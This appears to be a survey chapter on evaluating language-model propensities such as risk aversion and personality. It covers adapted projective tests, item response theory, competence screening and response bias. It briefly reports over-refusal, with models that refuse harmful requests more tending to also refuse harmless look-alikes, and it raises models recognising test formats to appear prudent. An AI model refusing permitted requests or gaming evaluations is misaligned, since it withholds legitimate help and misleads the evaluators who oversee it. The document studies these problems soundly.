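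Several evaluators have given situational judgement tests to language models without changing the format. Tests that depend on reaction times or on a respondent's inner conflicts need more adaptation.

### From reaction times to word pairs

A language model has no useful equivalent of a human reaction time. The delay before its answer depends mostly on the length of the text and how busy the computers are, and producing the next word takes about the same computation whether a pairing is familiar or strange. Researchers who adapt the Implicit Association Test therefore look at which words a model pairs rather than how long it takes.

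*Beyond BFI* (Ma, Gong et al., 2025) uses this approach to build the Core Sentiment Inventory, a set of 5,000 common nouns and verbs in English and another 5,000 in Chinese. A model receives 30 words at a time and must quickly label each "comedy" or "tragedy", depending on which it associates more closely with the word. The researchers then repeat the test with the words in a different order. The optimism score is the share of words labeled "comedy" both times, the pessimism score is the share labeled "tragedy" both times, and the neutrality score is the remaining share.

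On the English version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.73 for optimism and 0.13 for pessimism, while GPT-4o scored 0.48 and 0.27. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher for optimism than pessimism in English, but in Chinese it scored 0.28 for optimism and 0.48 for pessimism. None of the other five models in the study scored higher for pessimism than optimism in either language.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of "comedy" and "tragedy". Ma and colleagues also tried two other pairs of labels on three models, with these optimism scores:

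| Model | Comedy / tragedy | Good / bad | Enjoyable / unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Llama is the least optimistic of the three with the first pair and the most optimistic with the second. If the inventory measured general optimism, changing the labels might raise or lower all the scores, but it should not reverse the order of the models.

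Ma and colleagues report that the inventory is more reliable than the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice for 75% of words but for only 52% of questionnaire items. However, a model guessing evenly would repeat itself 50% of the time on the inventory, which has two labels, and 20% of the time on the questionnaire, which has five possible answers. Correcting for this gives scores of (0.75 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.50 and (0.52 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.40, so the inventory's advantage is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4o's neutrality score of 0.25 is also misleading, because only 4% of its answers were neutral or evasive. Most of the words counted as neutral were ones whose label changed between runs.

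The main evidence for validity comes from stories the models wrote. The researchers asked each model to write stories using sets of five words from the inventory, and varied the proportion of words in each set that the model had labelled "tragedy". Another model, Qwen2-72B, rated how tragic each model's 600 stories were. The correlation between the proportion of "tragedy" words and the ratings exceeded 0.85.

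This shows that the labels correlate with the tone of the stories, but not that a model with a higher pessimism score behaves more pessimistically. One of GPT-4o's sets contained "tears", "warning" and "spirits", and almost any writer would produce a darker story from those than from "home" and "show". A more informative test would use one model's labels to predict the tone of another model's stories. If they predicted it as well as they predict the tone of the first model's own stories, the correlation would reflect what the words mean rather than anything particular to the model. To support the overall scores, researchers would also need to compare many models on identical prompts.

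Little of the reasoning behind the human test applies to language models. A delay can reveal an association that a person would rather hide, because people cannot easily control their response times to within a fraction of a second. A model only chooses a label, and can choose a different one if its training favours cheerful or unbiased answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduced measured bias on such tests by up to 91% in some settings. Associations between words also differ from expectations about the future. GPT-4o linked "was", "had" and "been" to tragedy, which is hard to interpret as pessimism. Animal researchers come closer to measuring expectations by observing how an animal responds to a cue that could mean either reward or punishment.

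Evaluators may be able to recover some of the lost information from models that write out their reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared people's reaction times on content moderation dilemmas with the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models used to reason about the same dilemmas. Across 28 combinations of slurs, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.93. An evaluator could check whether a model reasons for longer when an unfamiliar pair of concepts shares a label. But longer reasoning might reflect a deliberate effort to avoid a stereotype, so it would not fully replace the reaction time of someone who has no time to think.

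### Stories by multimodal models

Models that accept images can take the Thematic Apperception Test almost unchanged. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the original pictures to 15 models. They ran each picture with each of three wordings of the instructions three times, so every model wrote 63 stories. Four models scored the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions of a scale that psychologists use for human stories. Higher scores indicate more mature ways of understanding oneself and other people.

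The researchers chose these four graders because their scores were closest to those of human experts on 90 sample stories. The scores differed by about 0.6 points on average, and the rank correlations were between 0.60 and 0.68. But all four were among the 15 models being tested, so they helped grade their own stories. If a model favours its own style of writing, this would raise its score.

The stories scored highest on character complexity, a coherent sense of self and explaining why people act as they do, with averages between 6.23 and 6.36. They scored lowest on self-esteem, commitment to moral standards and the handling of aggression, with averages between 4.92 and 5.54. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 6.7, and Llama 3.2 90B the lowest, 5.1.

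Larger and newer models generally did better, as one would expect if the test measured writing ability. Dzega and colleagues note that two of the three highest-scoring dimensions are correlated with intelligence in people. The low scores for aggression could reflect a tendency to avoid hostile material, which many developers train into their models, or a limited ability to write about it, and the study had no condition that could separate these explanations. The study therefore measures real features of the stories but does not show that they reveal motives. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that people have motives to project when they fill the gaps in a picture, whereas a model can fill them with whatever usually happens in stories about similar pictures.

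A model may also have seen the pictures before. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) chose the Thematic Apperception Test partly because its images are not widely available online, which makes memorised answers less likely. Because of the same risk, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created new pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences for *GenPT*. One model responded to these while playing a character with known traits, and another interpreted its answers to estimate those traits. The researchers could then check the estimates against the known traits.

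For the Big Five personality traits, ordinary questionnaires gave the right one of five levels 37% of the time, and the new tests did so 24% to 33% of the time, depending on which model interpreted them. For depression, the new tests gave the right level for three to six of 15 characters and the questionnaire for two, but guessing at random among the four levels would get about four right.

The new tests were also less stable. When Wang and colleagues told the characters that they were in a job interview, the questionnaire's Big Five results had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 with the earlier ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the new tests, agreement was between 0.23 and 0.63. On suicide risk, the questionnaire answers shifted towards healthier ones, while results on the new tests showed no consistent shift in that direction. However, the new tests' suicide-risk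 results had close to zero or negative agreement with the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the small number of characters, but random answers would also show no consistent shift, so the lack of a shift is weak evidence that the new tests resist faking.

### Reasoning problems for models

James's format needs neither reaction times nor pictures, which makes it easier to adapt. An item for risk appetite might describe a delivery firm that switched to a shorter road that sometimes floods. The road stayed dry all year and profits rose. A model then has to choose the most reasonable conclusion:

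- The firm was lucky, and a flood could still wipe out the gain.
- The firm had been losing money by being too careful.
- Higher profits keep roads dry.
- The vans used the longer road all year.

The first two conclusions are defensible and the others are not, so the others serve as a control for careless reading. A model that usually chose the second conclusion over many such items would score high for risk appetite.

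The score would still need a new justification. James assumed that people develop biased reasoning to protect their self-image, but there is no need to assume this of a model. A model might prefer the second conclusion because business writing often praises bold decisions. This preference could be a real propensity, but only if it also affected what the model recommended or did when the risks were real. In people, scores with a reliability of 0.76 had a correlation of only 0.16 with the behaviour they were meant to predict, which is a reason for caution.

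The training data probably also covers how to score this test, so a model may already have had something like the training that Schoen and colleagues found people needed to make themselves look good. New items alone would not stop it from recognising the format. An evaluator could include trap items with a cautious but implausible answer, and treat a model that often chooses that answer as trying to look prudent.

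## Separating a propensity from a capability

If a model gives bad advice about a risky investment, it may be too cautious, too bold or bad at arithmetic. Counting its failures does not show which. One remedy is to describe mathematically how tendencies and skills each affect the chance of success. A simpler one is to test the skill separately and exclude the models that lack it.

### Item response theory

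Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, predicts how likely each respondent is to pass each item. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability depends on one number for the respondent and two for the item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which is positive. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones. The difficulty is therefore the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of passing. On an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, respondents with abilities of 0, 1 and 3 pass 27%, 50% and 88% of the time. Discrimination controls how steeply the probability of passing rises with ability.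 Raising it from 1 to 3 would lower the pass rate of a respondent with an ability of 0 from 27% to 5%.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares this model with a simpler one, in which all items have the same discrimination, and a richer one with a floor, *c*, for lucky guesses:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

On a question with three options, *c* might be one third, because a respondent who knows nothing can still guess right.

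To score a respondent, an evaluator finds the ability that makes its passes and failures most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models, using difficulties and discriminations fixed beforehand. Evaluators can compare these abilities even between models that answered different questions, which they can't do with raw pass rates. But the scale has no natural zero or unit. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, evaluators have to fix it by convention, for example by setting the average ability to zero. They also have to check that the items work the same way for different groups of respondents.

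*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, roughly ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%.

### Too much of a trait

The two-parameter curve only rises, so it always gives the highest chance of success to the model furthest along the scale and cannot describe a trait that a model can have too much of. In the earlier choice between $10 for certain and gambles for $30 or $500, a reckless model and a very cautious one both fail if the goal is to maximize the average payoff. If an evaluator fitted an "ability" to many such items, both models would get low scores, which would not show that their tendencies are opposite.

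A benchmark of harmful requests can detect too little refusal but not too much, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Fitting a separate rising curve to each benchmark can hide this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted such curves and then compared the models' abilities across benchmarks. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, models that were better at refusing tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77.

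An evaluator could put both kinds of request on a single scale of strictness by using a rising curve for the harmful ones and a falling curve for the harmless ones. This works if a model can err in only one direction on each item. A model choosing between $10, $30 and $500 can err in either direction, so that item needs a curve that rises and then falls. Psychologists have long used such curves to measure attitudes, because people with views on either side of a moderate statement may reject it.

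### The ideal-band model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build a curve of this kind by multiplying two logistic curves. Each item has an ideal band with a lower edge *l* and an upper edge *u*, and θ now stands for the model's propensity:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The left-hand factor is close to 1 when the propensity is well above the band's lower edge, and the right-hand factor is close to 1 when the propensity is well below the upper edge. Their product is therefore high only when the propensity is inside the band.

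This formula gives poor results for narrow bands. Let *r* be half the width of the band. At the midpoint, both factors equal σ(ar), so with a slope of 1 the chance of success is σ(2)² = 0.78 for the band [−3, 1], but only σ(0.5)² = 0.39 for the band [0, 1]. A model with exactly the right propensity would fail the second item most of the time just because the band is narrow. In the earlier example of the red and blue pots, if only $1 is added to the blue pot, a model should pass only if its liking for red is weak, but a model with no such liking should still pass every time.

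Dividing the formula by its value at the midpoint raises the peak to 1 but creates another problem. For the band [0, 1], the chance of success at the edges becomes 0.94, so the edges no longer mark where a model starts to fail. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore also make the curve steeper when the band is narrow. They replace the slope *a* with

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

and the final formula is

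P(pass) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

The chance of success is now exactly 1 at the midpoint of any band. With a slope of 1, it is between 0.5 and 0.57 at the edges, whatever the width. The correction shrinks as the band widens and e^(1/r) approaches 1. The researchers chose this correction because it has these properties, not because the nature of propensities requires it.

The formula includes capability as a special case, a trait that a model can never have too much of. As the upper edge moves towards infinity, the right-hand factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes the two-parameter model with difficulty *l*.

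For an item with the band [−3, 1] and a slope of 1, half the width is 2 and the adjusted slope is 1 + e^0.5 − 1 = 1.65. The divisor is σ(3.30)² = 0.930.

| Propensity θ | σ(1.65(θ + 3)) | σ(1.65(1 − θ)) | Product | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.930 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

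The curve is symmetrical, so the chance of success is also 0.54 at −3 and 0.17 at −4.

### Estimating a model's propensity

The evaluator again looks for the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. On the scale for risk aversion, positive values mean caution and negative values mean a liking for risk. Suppose a model takes the 50% chance of $30, which passes the item with the band [−3, 1]. It also takes a 75.2% chance of $515 over a guaranteed $500, which fails an item with the band [−1, 3]. The likelihood of this pair of answers is the chance of passing the first item multiplied by the chance of failing the second:

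| Propensity θ | Chance of passing [−3, 1] | Chance of failing [−1, 3] | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The best estimate is close to −2, a fairly strong preference for risk. Two answers leave a wide range of plausible values, and a real test would use hundreds.

The curve does not allow for slips: it makes success certain at the midpoint, so a single careless failure rules out that exact value of θ, however well it fits the other answers. The curve also has no floor for guessing, although the study's items have three options and a model that answers at random will pass about a third of them. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a floor to the two-parameter model, it improved the fit on one of their eight benchmarks by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter one. The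 missing floor may therefore matter little in practice, although those benchmarks mostly score free-form replies, which are harder to get right by luck.

Most uses of item response theory estimate task difficulty from many respondents' answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 read a rubric describing seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to 3, and judge the lowest and highest levels at which an agent would still choose the correct option. An evaluator can therefore score one model without testing any others, and can assign these bands to tasks written for other purposes. However, every estimate depends on the annotating model's judgement.

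The annotator's bands also don't quite fit the formula, because GPT-4.1 had to write 3 as the upper edge if even the most extreme level would pass. An agent with an absolute preference for certainty would always take the guaranteed $500 in the second item above, but the formula gives that agent only a 54% chance of doing so if an evaluator enters the item's band literally as [−1, 3]. Treating an edge at −3 or 3 as unlimited would avoid this.

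### Pushing models up and down the scale

The researchers tested their model on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They generated 1,412 multiple-choice items, about 350 per propensity, and kept them easy so that failures would reflect tendencies rather than a lack of skill. Two of the three options usually appeal to agents biased in opposite directions, and the third is either unrelated to the propensity or clearly worse. In one item, the options are a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. The yellow car is the correct choice, and the annotated band is [−2, 2].

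The tests were run on twelve models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered once without a system prompt and once under each of seven system prompts specifying how biased it should be. For risk, these ranged from an "absolute and unconditional preference for maximum possible upside" at −3, through no systematic preference at 0, to an equally absolute preference for certainty at 3.

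The estimates mostly followed the prompts. The correlation between the prompted level and the estimated propensity was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, including all 12 for colour. Introversion was much harder to shift. Only four models reached 0.9, and Nvidia's Nemotron reached only 0.12. Qwen 3 4B Thinking's estimated propensity for risk was 3.64 when the prompt gave it a strong preference for risk, about the same as when the prompt called for absolute caution.

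Estimates can correlate highly with the prompted levels without matching them. Llama 3.2's estimates for ultracrepidarianism had a correlation of 0.95 but ran only from −1.64 to −0.18, and the model stayed slightly on the prudent side even when prompted for maximum overconfidence. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the model either could not follow the prompts or resisted them.

### Predicting success on other tasks

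If propensities affect ordinary performance, accounting for them should improve predictions about tasks not designed to reveal them. The researchers tested this with random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. For each language model, they trained two versions to predict which items the model would pass. The first used only ratings of how much each item demands of 18 capabilities, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. The second also used the item's propensity bands.

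The study compares the two versions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen item that the model passed higher than a randomly chosen item that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a classifier might score two passed items 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed items 0.7 and 0.2. The passed item scores higher in three of the four pairs of one passed and one failed item, so the AUROC is 0.75.

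The main test used 12 language models and six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and LSAT admissions tests. When the researchers trained the classifiers on five benchmarks and tested them on the sixth, adding the propensity bands raised the AUROC by an average of 0.019. The AUROC rose for 10 of the 12 models, and the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0068). When the training and test items came from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015 and was not significant (p = 0.38).

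A gain of 0.019 means about two more pairs in every hundred are in the right order. The gain is small, but it appears on unfamiliar benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 12 models come from only four families and were all tested on the same six benchmarks.

The classifiers received the items' bands but no estimate of the language model's own propensity, θ. The result therefore shows that the bands contain information about which items models fail, but not that knowing a model's θ would improve the predictions.

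The same limitation applies to a second test, which used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying text. Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the prompt had biased the language models. But this band rates how likely a question is to make a model overreach, so it may only have helped the classifier recognise the unanswerable questions.

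This second test did support describing each item with two edges instead of a single ideal point. With a single point, a task that the propensity doesn't affect looks the same as one that requires perfect neutrality, because both have a midpoint of 0. When the researchers replaced the bands with their midpoints, the AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by 0.009 to 0.017, and five of the drops were significant.

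### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues) extended the materials to 28 propensities, including altruism, conformity, need for power and the Big Five personality traits. Experts wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o generated 8,376 items. Each item has one option that serves a stated goal, one that expresses the bias and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. GPT-4o also labelled each item with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned a band without seeing that label.

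The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the six intended bands were equally common and a rater who answered [−2, 2] every time would have been within one level on four of the six bands, or 67% of items.

An annotation error of one level can also substantially change the predicted chance of success. If an item's true band is [−3, 1] and the annotator writes [−3, 0], the predicted chance for a model with a propensity of 1 drops from 54% to 14%.

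Agreement was worst where the intended band ended at 0. Fewer than 9% of these items matched exactly, because GPT-5.1 tended to extend their bands past 0. These items should separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one. Across propensities, exact agreement ranged from 6% for psychopathy to 62% for cooperativeness.

All six intended bands reach one end of the scale, so each item can detect a bias in only one direction. An evaluator could therefore analyse the battery with ordinary rising and falling curves, and the hump-shaped curve would add little.

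Even perfect agreement would not show that the bands are correct, because both came from language models using the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the bands have no ground truth. They also did not estimate any model's propensity, so they have not tested whether the battery can measure anything useful about a model.

### Instructions and dispositions

The prompts in the earlier experiments nearly dictated the answers. The one for strong risk aversion told the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. A model that obeys this rule will get a high estimate for risk aversion, whatever it would do without the prompt. The experiments therefore show that instructions can change a model's score, but not whether its unprompted score reflects a stable disposition.

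Some of the unprompted risk-aversion scores are doubtful. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, far more risk-seeking than the −0.27 it scored under the most extreme risk-seeking prompt. When the prompt asked for no systematic preference, it scored 1.33, on the cautious side. Llama 3.2 is the smallest of the 12 models, so many of its unprompted failures may have been the kind of mistakes that the easy items were supposed to prevent.

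GPT-4o and o1 both scored −1.34 without a prompt, with a standard error of only 0.02, but the curve fitted their answers poorly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a pseudo-R² for each estimate, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no improvement on a simple baseline. It was −0.03 for both models, slightly worse than the baseline, and 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12. A low value can be harmless, since a neutral model that passes nearly every item leaves little variation to explain, but a small standard error is reassuring only if the curve fits.

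A more basic limitation is that the method scores success, so every item needs an answer that is right for a stated goal. The question of whether a 45-year-old client should hold 40% or 65% of her savings in stocks has no such answer, and therefore no ideal band. An evaluator could estimate θ from other items and check whether it predicts the model's recommendation, but these experiments did not test this.

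Separating the two is harder with capable models. A model that calculates the expected values and picks the highest will pass every item that rewards doing so, and its estimate will be near neutral. Passing both example items above gives an estimate of exactly 0. The same model might still be very cautious with a client's savings when nobody has told it what to maximise.

### Competence screening

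A simpler approach is to measure skill on a separate task. Fish and colleagues did this with versions of their economic tasks that stated only one goal, and called the result a competency score. In one of the original tasks, they asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and worked out the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. In the competency version, the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted, so each choice was right or wrong.

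Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices implied an interest rate of 11.4%, and GPT-5 mini's implied 3.8%. Their competency scores were 0.97 and 1.00, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the difference. On another test, in which models assigned work to employees and had to balance revenue against equal pay, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.71 for competency, so its balance between the two goals may have been partly accidental.

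Competence alone does not make a propensity score meaningful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.97 for competence on the work assignments, but on a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (revenue), each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. It could pursue either goal but did not balance them consistently. Fish and colleagues therefore also report a reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation across runs. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.65 for reliability, compared with 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.5.

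In their later study of risk, Fish and colleagues included only models that met requirements for competence and reliability, which excluded 25 of 54. Seven of nine Anthropic models qualified, but only two of nine from DeepSeek and one of six from Moonshot did, so the findings may not apply to other models that people use. Two newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both released after September 25, 2026, also failed to qualify. Within the original group, more capable models gave more consistent answers, so the requirements may exclude fewer models as capabilities improve.

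Screening doesn't require ideal bands or assumptions about the shape of a curve. Only the competence task needs an answer key, so the main test can use questions without one, such as requests for investment advice.

The weakness of a pass-or-fail capability test is that it treats skill as something a model either has or lacks. The evaluator has to judge where to set the pass mark, and a model that answers 95% of textbook questions about risk correctly can still overlook that a client needs her money in two years. The model might also choose a safe investment because it overestimates the danger of the alternative rather than because it dislikes risk. To check whether the model overlooked a fact about the client, an evaluator could follow each request for advice with a factual question, such as when she needs the money, and discard the advice if the answer is wrong.

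## Separating a disposition from a response bias

A model that passes every check on its skill can still get a misleading score because of a response bias, a tendency to choose certain answers regardless of the question's content. Suppose a questionnaire measures anxiety with statements such as "I worry about things", which respondents rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A model that tends to choose high numbers for any statement will score as anxious. Similarly, if a test of risk appetite always lists the gamble as option B, a model that tends to choose the letter B will score as risk-seeking. Because the bias is consistent, repeating the test won't expose it, and the steady answers may look like evidence of a stable trait.

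### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

A test can detect the bias only if it has items on which the trait and the bias push answers in opposite directions. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because a high rating indicates more anxiety, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because a high rating indicates less. An anxious respondent rates the first statement high and the second low, whereas a respondent who favors high numbers rates both high.

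Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write respondent *i*'s answer to item *j* as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and θ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The sign *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The bias *b* moves every answer up or down by the same amount, and ε is random noise. Over many items the noise roughly cancels, so the average forward answer *F* and the average reverse answer *R* are

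F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2
b = (F + R)/2 − m

Two respondents with identical forward answers can then turn out to be very different:

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 + 2.4/2 = 4.2 | 6.0/2 − 3 = 0 |
| Second respondent | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0 |

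Suppose two respondents rate statements about anxiety from 1 to 5. The first is anxious, while the second is close to the midpoint but rates every statement a point too high. Both would score 4.2 if every item were forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates anxiety. If every item were reverse-keyed and scored by subtracting the answer from 6, the second respondent would score 2.2. An evaluator could therefore make this respondent look anxious or calm by choosing the items.

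Most questionnaires reverse-key only some of their items. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the disposition and b is the response bias. Reversing a quarter of the items halves the bias in the score, and reversing half of them removes it.

### Fifty-six models and two human samples

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 tests to 56 models. Five of the tests measured the Big Five personality traits, using a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. The other 24 came from a battery of risk questionnaires and gambling tasks with answers from 1,507 people.

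The main analysis correlates the forward and reverse averages across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise together and it is positive. When trait and bias are independent and the noise is small, the correlation is

ρ = (var(b) − var(θ)) / (var(b) + var(θ))

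and the share of the variation that comes from bias is therefore (1 + ρ)/2.

For neuroticism, the trait that covers anxiety, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Bias therefore accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, the shares were 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements, but they don't explain the result, because the correlations without them still imply shares of about 78% to 87%.

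The bias also made tests look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the average correlation between items. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. But the average correlation between items fell steeply as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. Across the 29 tests, Meyer and colleagues found that the two correlated at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

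Suppose, for example, that the models taking a ten-item test differ only in bias, and that the evaluator reverses the scores on the reverse-keyed items as usual. Two items with the same keying then have a correlation of 1, and two with opposite keying have a correlation of −1. If all ten items are forward-keyed, the average correlation is 1. If five are forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed, 20 of the 45 pairs have the same keying and 25 don't, so the average correlation is (20 − 25)/45, or about −0.11.

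The pattern was similar for behavioural tasks, in which models chose between options instead of describing themselves. Alpha was −0.52 on one such task, so switching from questionnaires to choices doesn't remove the problem. However, the comparison with people is less reliable for these tasks. In one task, the position of the gamble depended on whether the choice involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model with the same habit would keep choosing the same position and so look biased, although it was responding to the content. In another task, the order of the options was randomised for people but fixed for the models.

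### Do models share a trait?

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are "not properties of the models themselves". The 81% to 90% figure can't establish this, because it concerns differences between models, and bias can account for most of those differences when the models have similar trait levels. If people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their biases one of 0.2, bias accounts for 0.04/(0.36 + 0.04), or 10%, of the variation. In a group of models whose biases vary just as much but whose trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.1, bias accounts for 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04), or 80%.

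Developers use similar data and methods, so their assistants could well have similar dispositions. If post-training gave every model a neuroticism of about 1.5, each model would be stably calm and the share could still be 80%. A low alpha on a balanced test doesn't rule this out either, because alpha depends on how well the items separate respondents and can't detect a trait that they all have to the same degree.

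But the models' estimated traits were near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because a strong disposition shared by all the models would have put the estimates near one end. It is also evidence against socially desirable responding as the main influence, since a model giving socially desirable answers would score low on neuroticism and high on agreeableness.

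It is much weaker evidence that the models have no dispositions. A model that answers 4 to everything averages 4 on both forward and reverse items, so the formulas give it a trait of exactly 3 and a bias of 1. An estimate near the midpoint can therefore come from a moderate respondent or from one that ignores the statements. Some of the questionnaire's statements may also give a model little to respond to, such as "I like to go to parties". A model's failure to answer that item meaningfully is little evidence of whether it recommends risky investments. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that human tests may not be valid for models and that better tests might reveal stable dispositions.

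Some evidence suggests that models differ in stable ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how exciting, funny or masculine each word was. The models rated each word five times, and the analysis divided the variation into four parts: agreement among the models about a word, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, its particular reaction to that word, and noise. Particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. A uniform preference for high numbers can't explain these reactions, because it would raise the ratings of all words equally. A habit of using the ends of the scale could explain some of them, because it pushes high ratings up and low ones down. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict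 what a model does.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire designed around patterns in models' own answers. One scale measures how readily a model claims states such as distress or a loss of control, and the other measures how readily it claims warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Forty-one models answered three versions of the questionnaire that shared no wording. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 on average across versions, and at 0.93 when one version was repeated after eight months.

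Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so two thirds of any response bias remains in the score, and bias alone could produce correlations like these. But bias would raise a model's scores on both scales by similar amounts, so the two scales should correlate almost as strongly with each other as two versions of the same scale do. The correlation between the two scales was only 0.27. Unless the two traits are negatively related, most of the agreement between versions must reflect the items' content. Fish and colleagues also found that their risk surveys predicted how risky the models' written advice was, which is evidence from outside questionnaires.

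### Model size and temperature

Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The median was 7.5 billion. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore mostly describes small models rather than the assistants most people use.

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and none was statistically significant. *RBCorr* (2026), which tests a correction for label preferences, similarly found that larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller versions of the same model, but it did not find that the preferences disappear.

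The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, showed less bias than the open-weight models. Their median bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. On an index that also covered some of the risk tests, proprietary models averaged 0.23, open-weight models 0.48 and the average person 0.09. The human figure understates people's bias because the researchers averaged people's answers before computing it, so opposite biases partly cancelled. Forward and reverse averages were still positively correlated among the proprietary models, which implies that bias accounted for more than half of the differences between them, but ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

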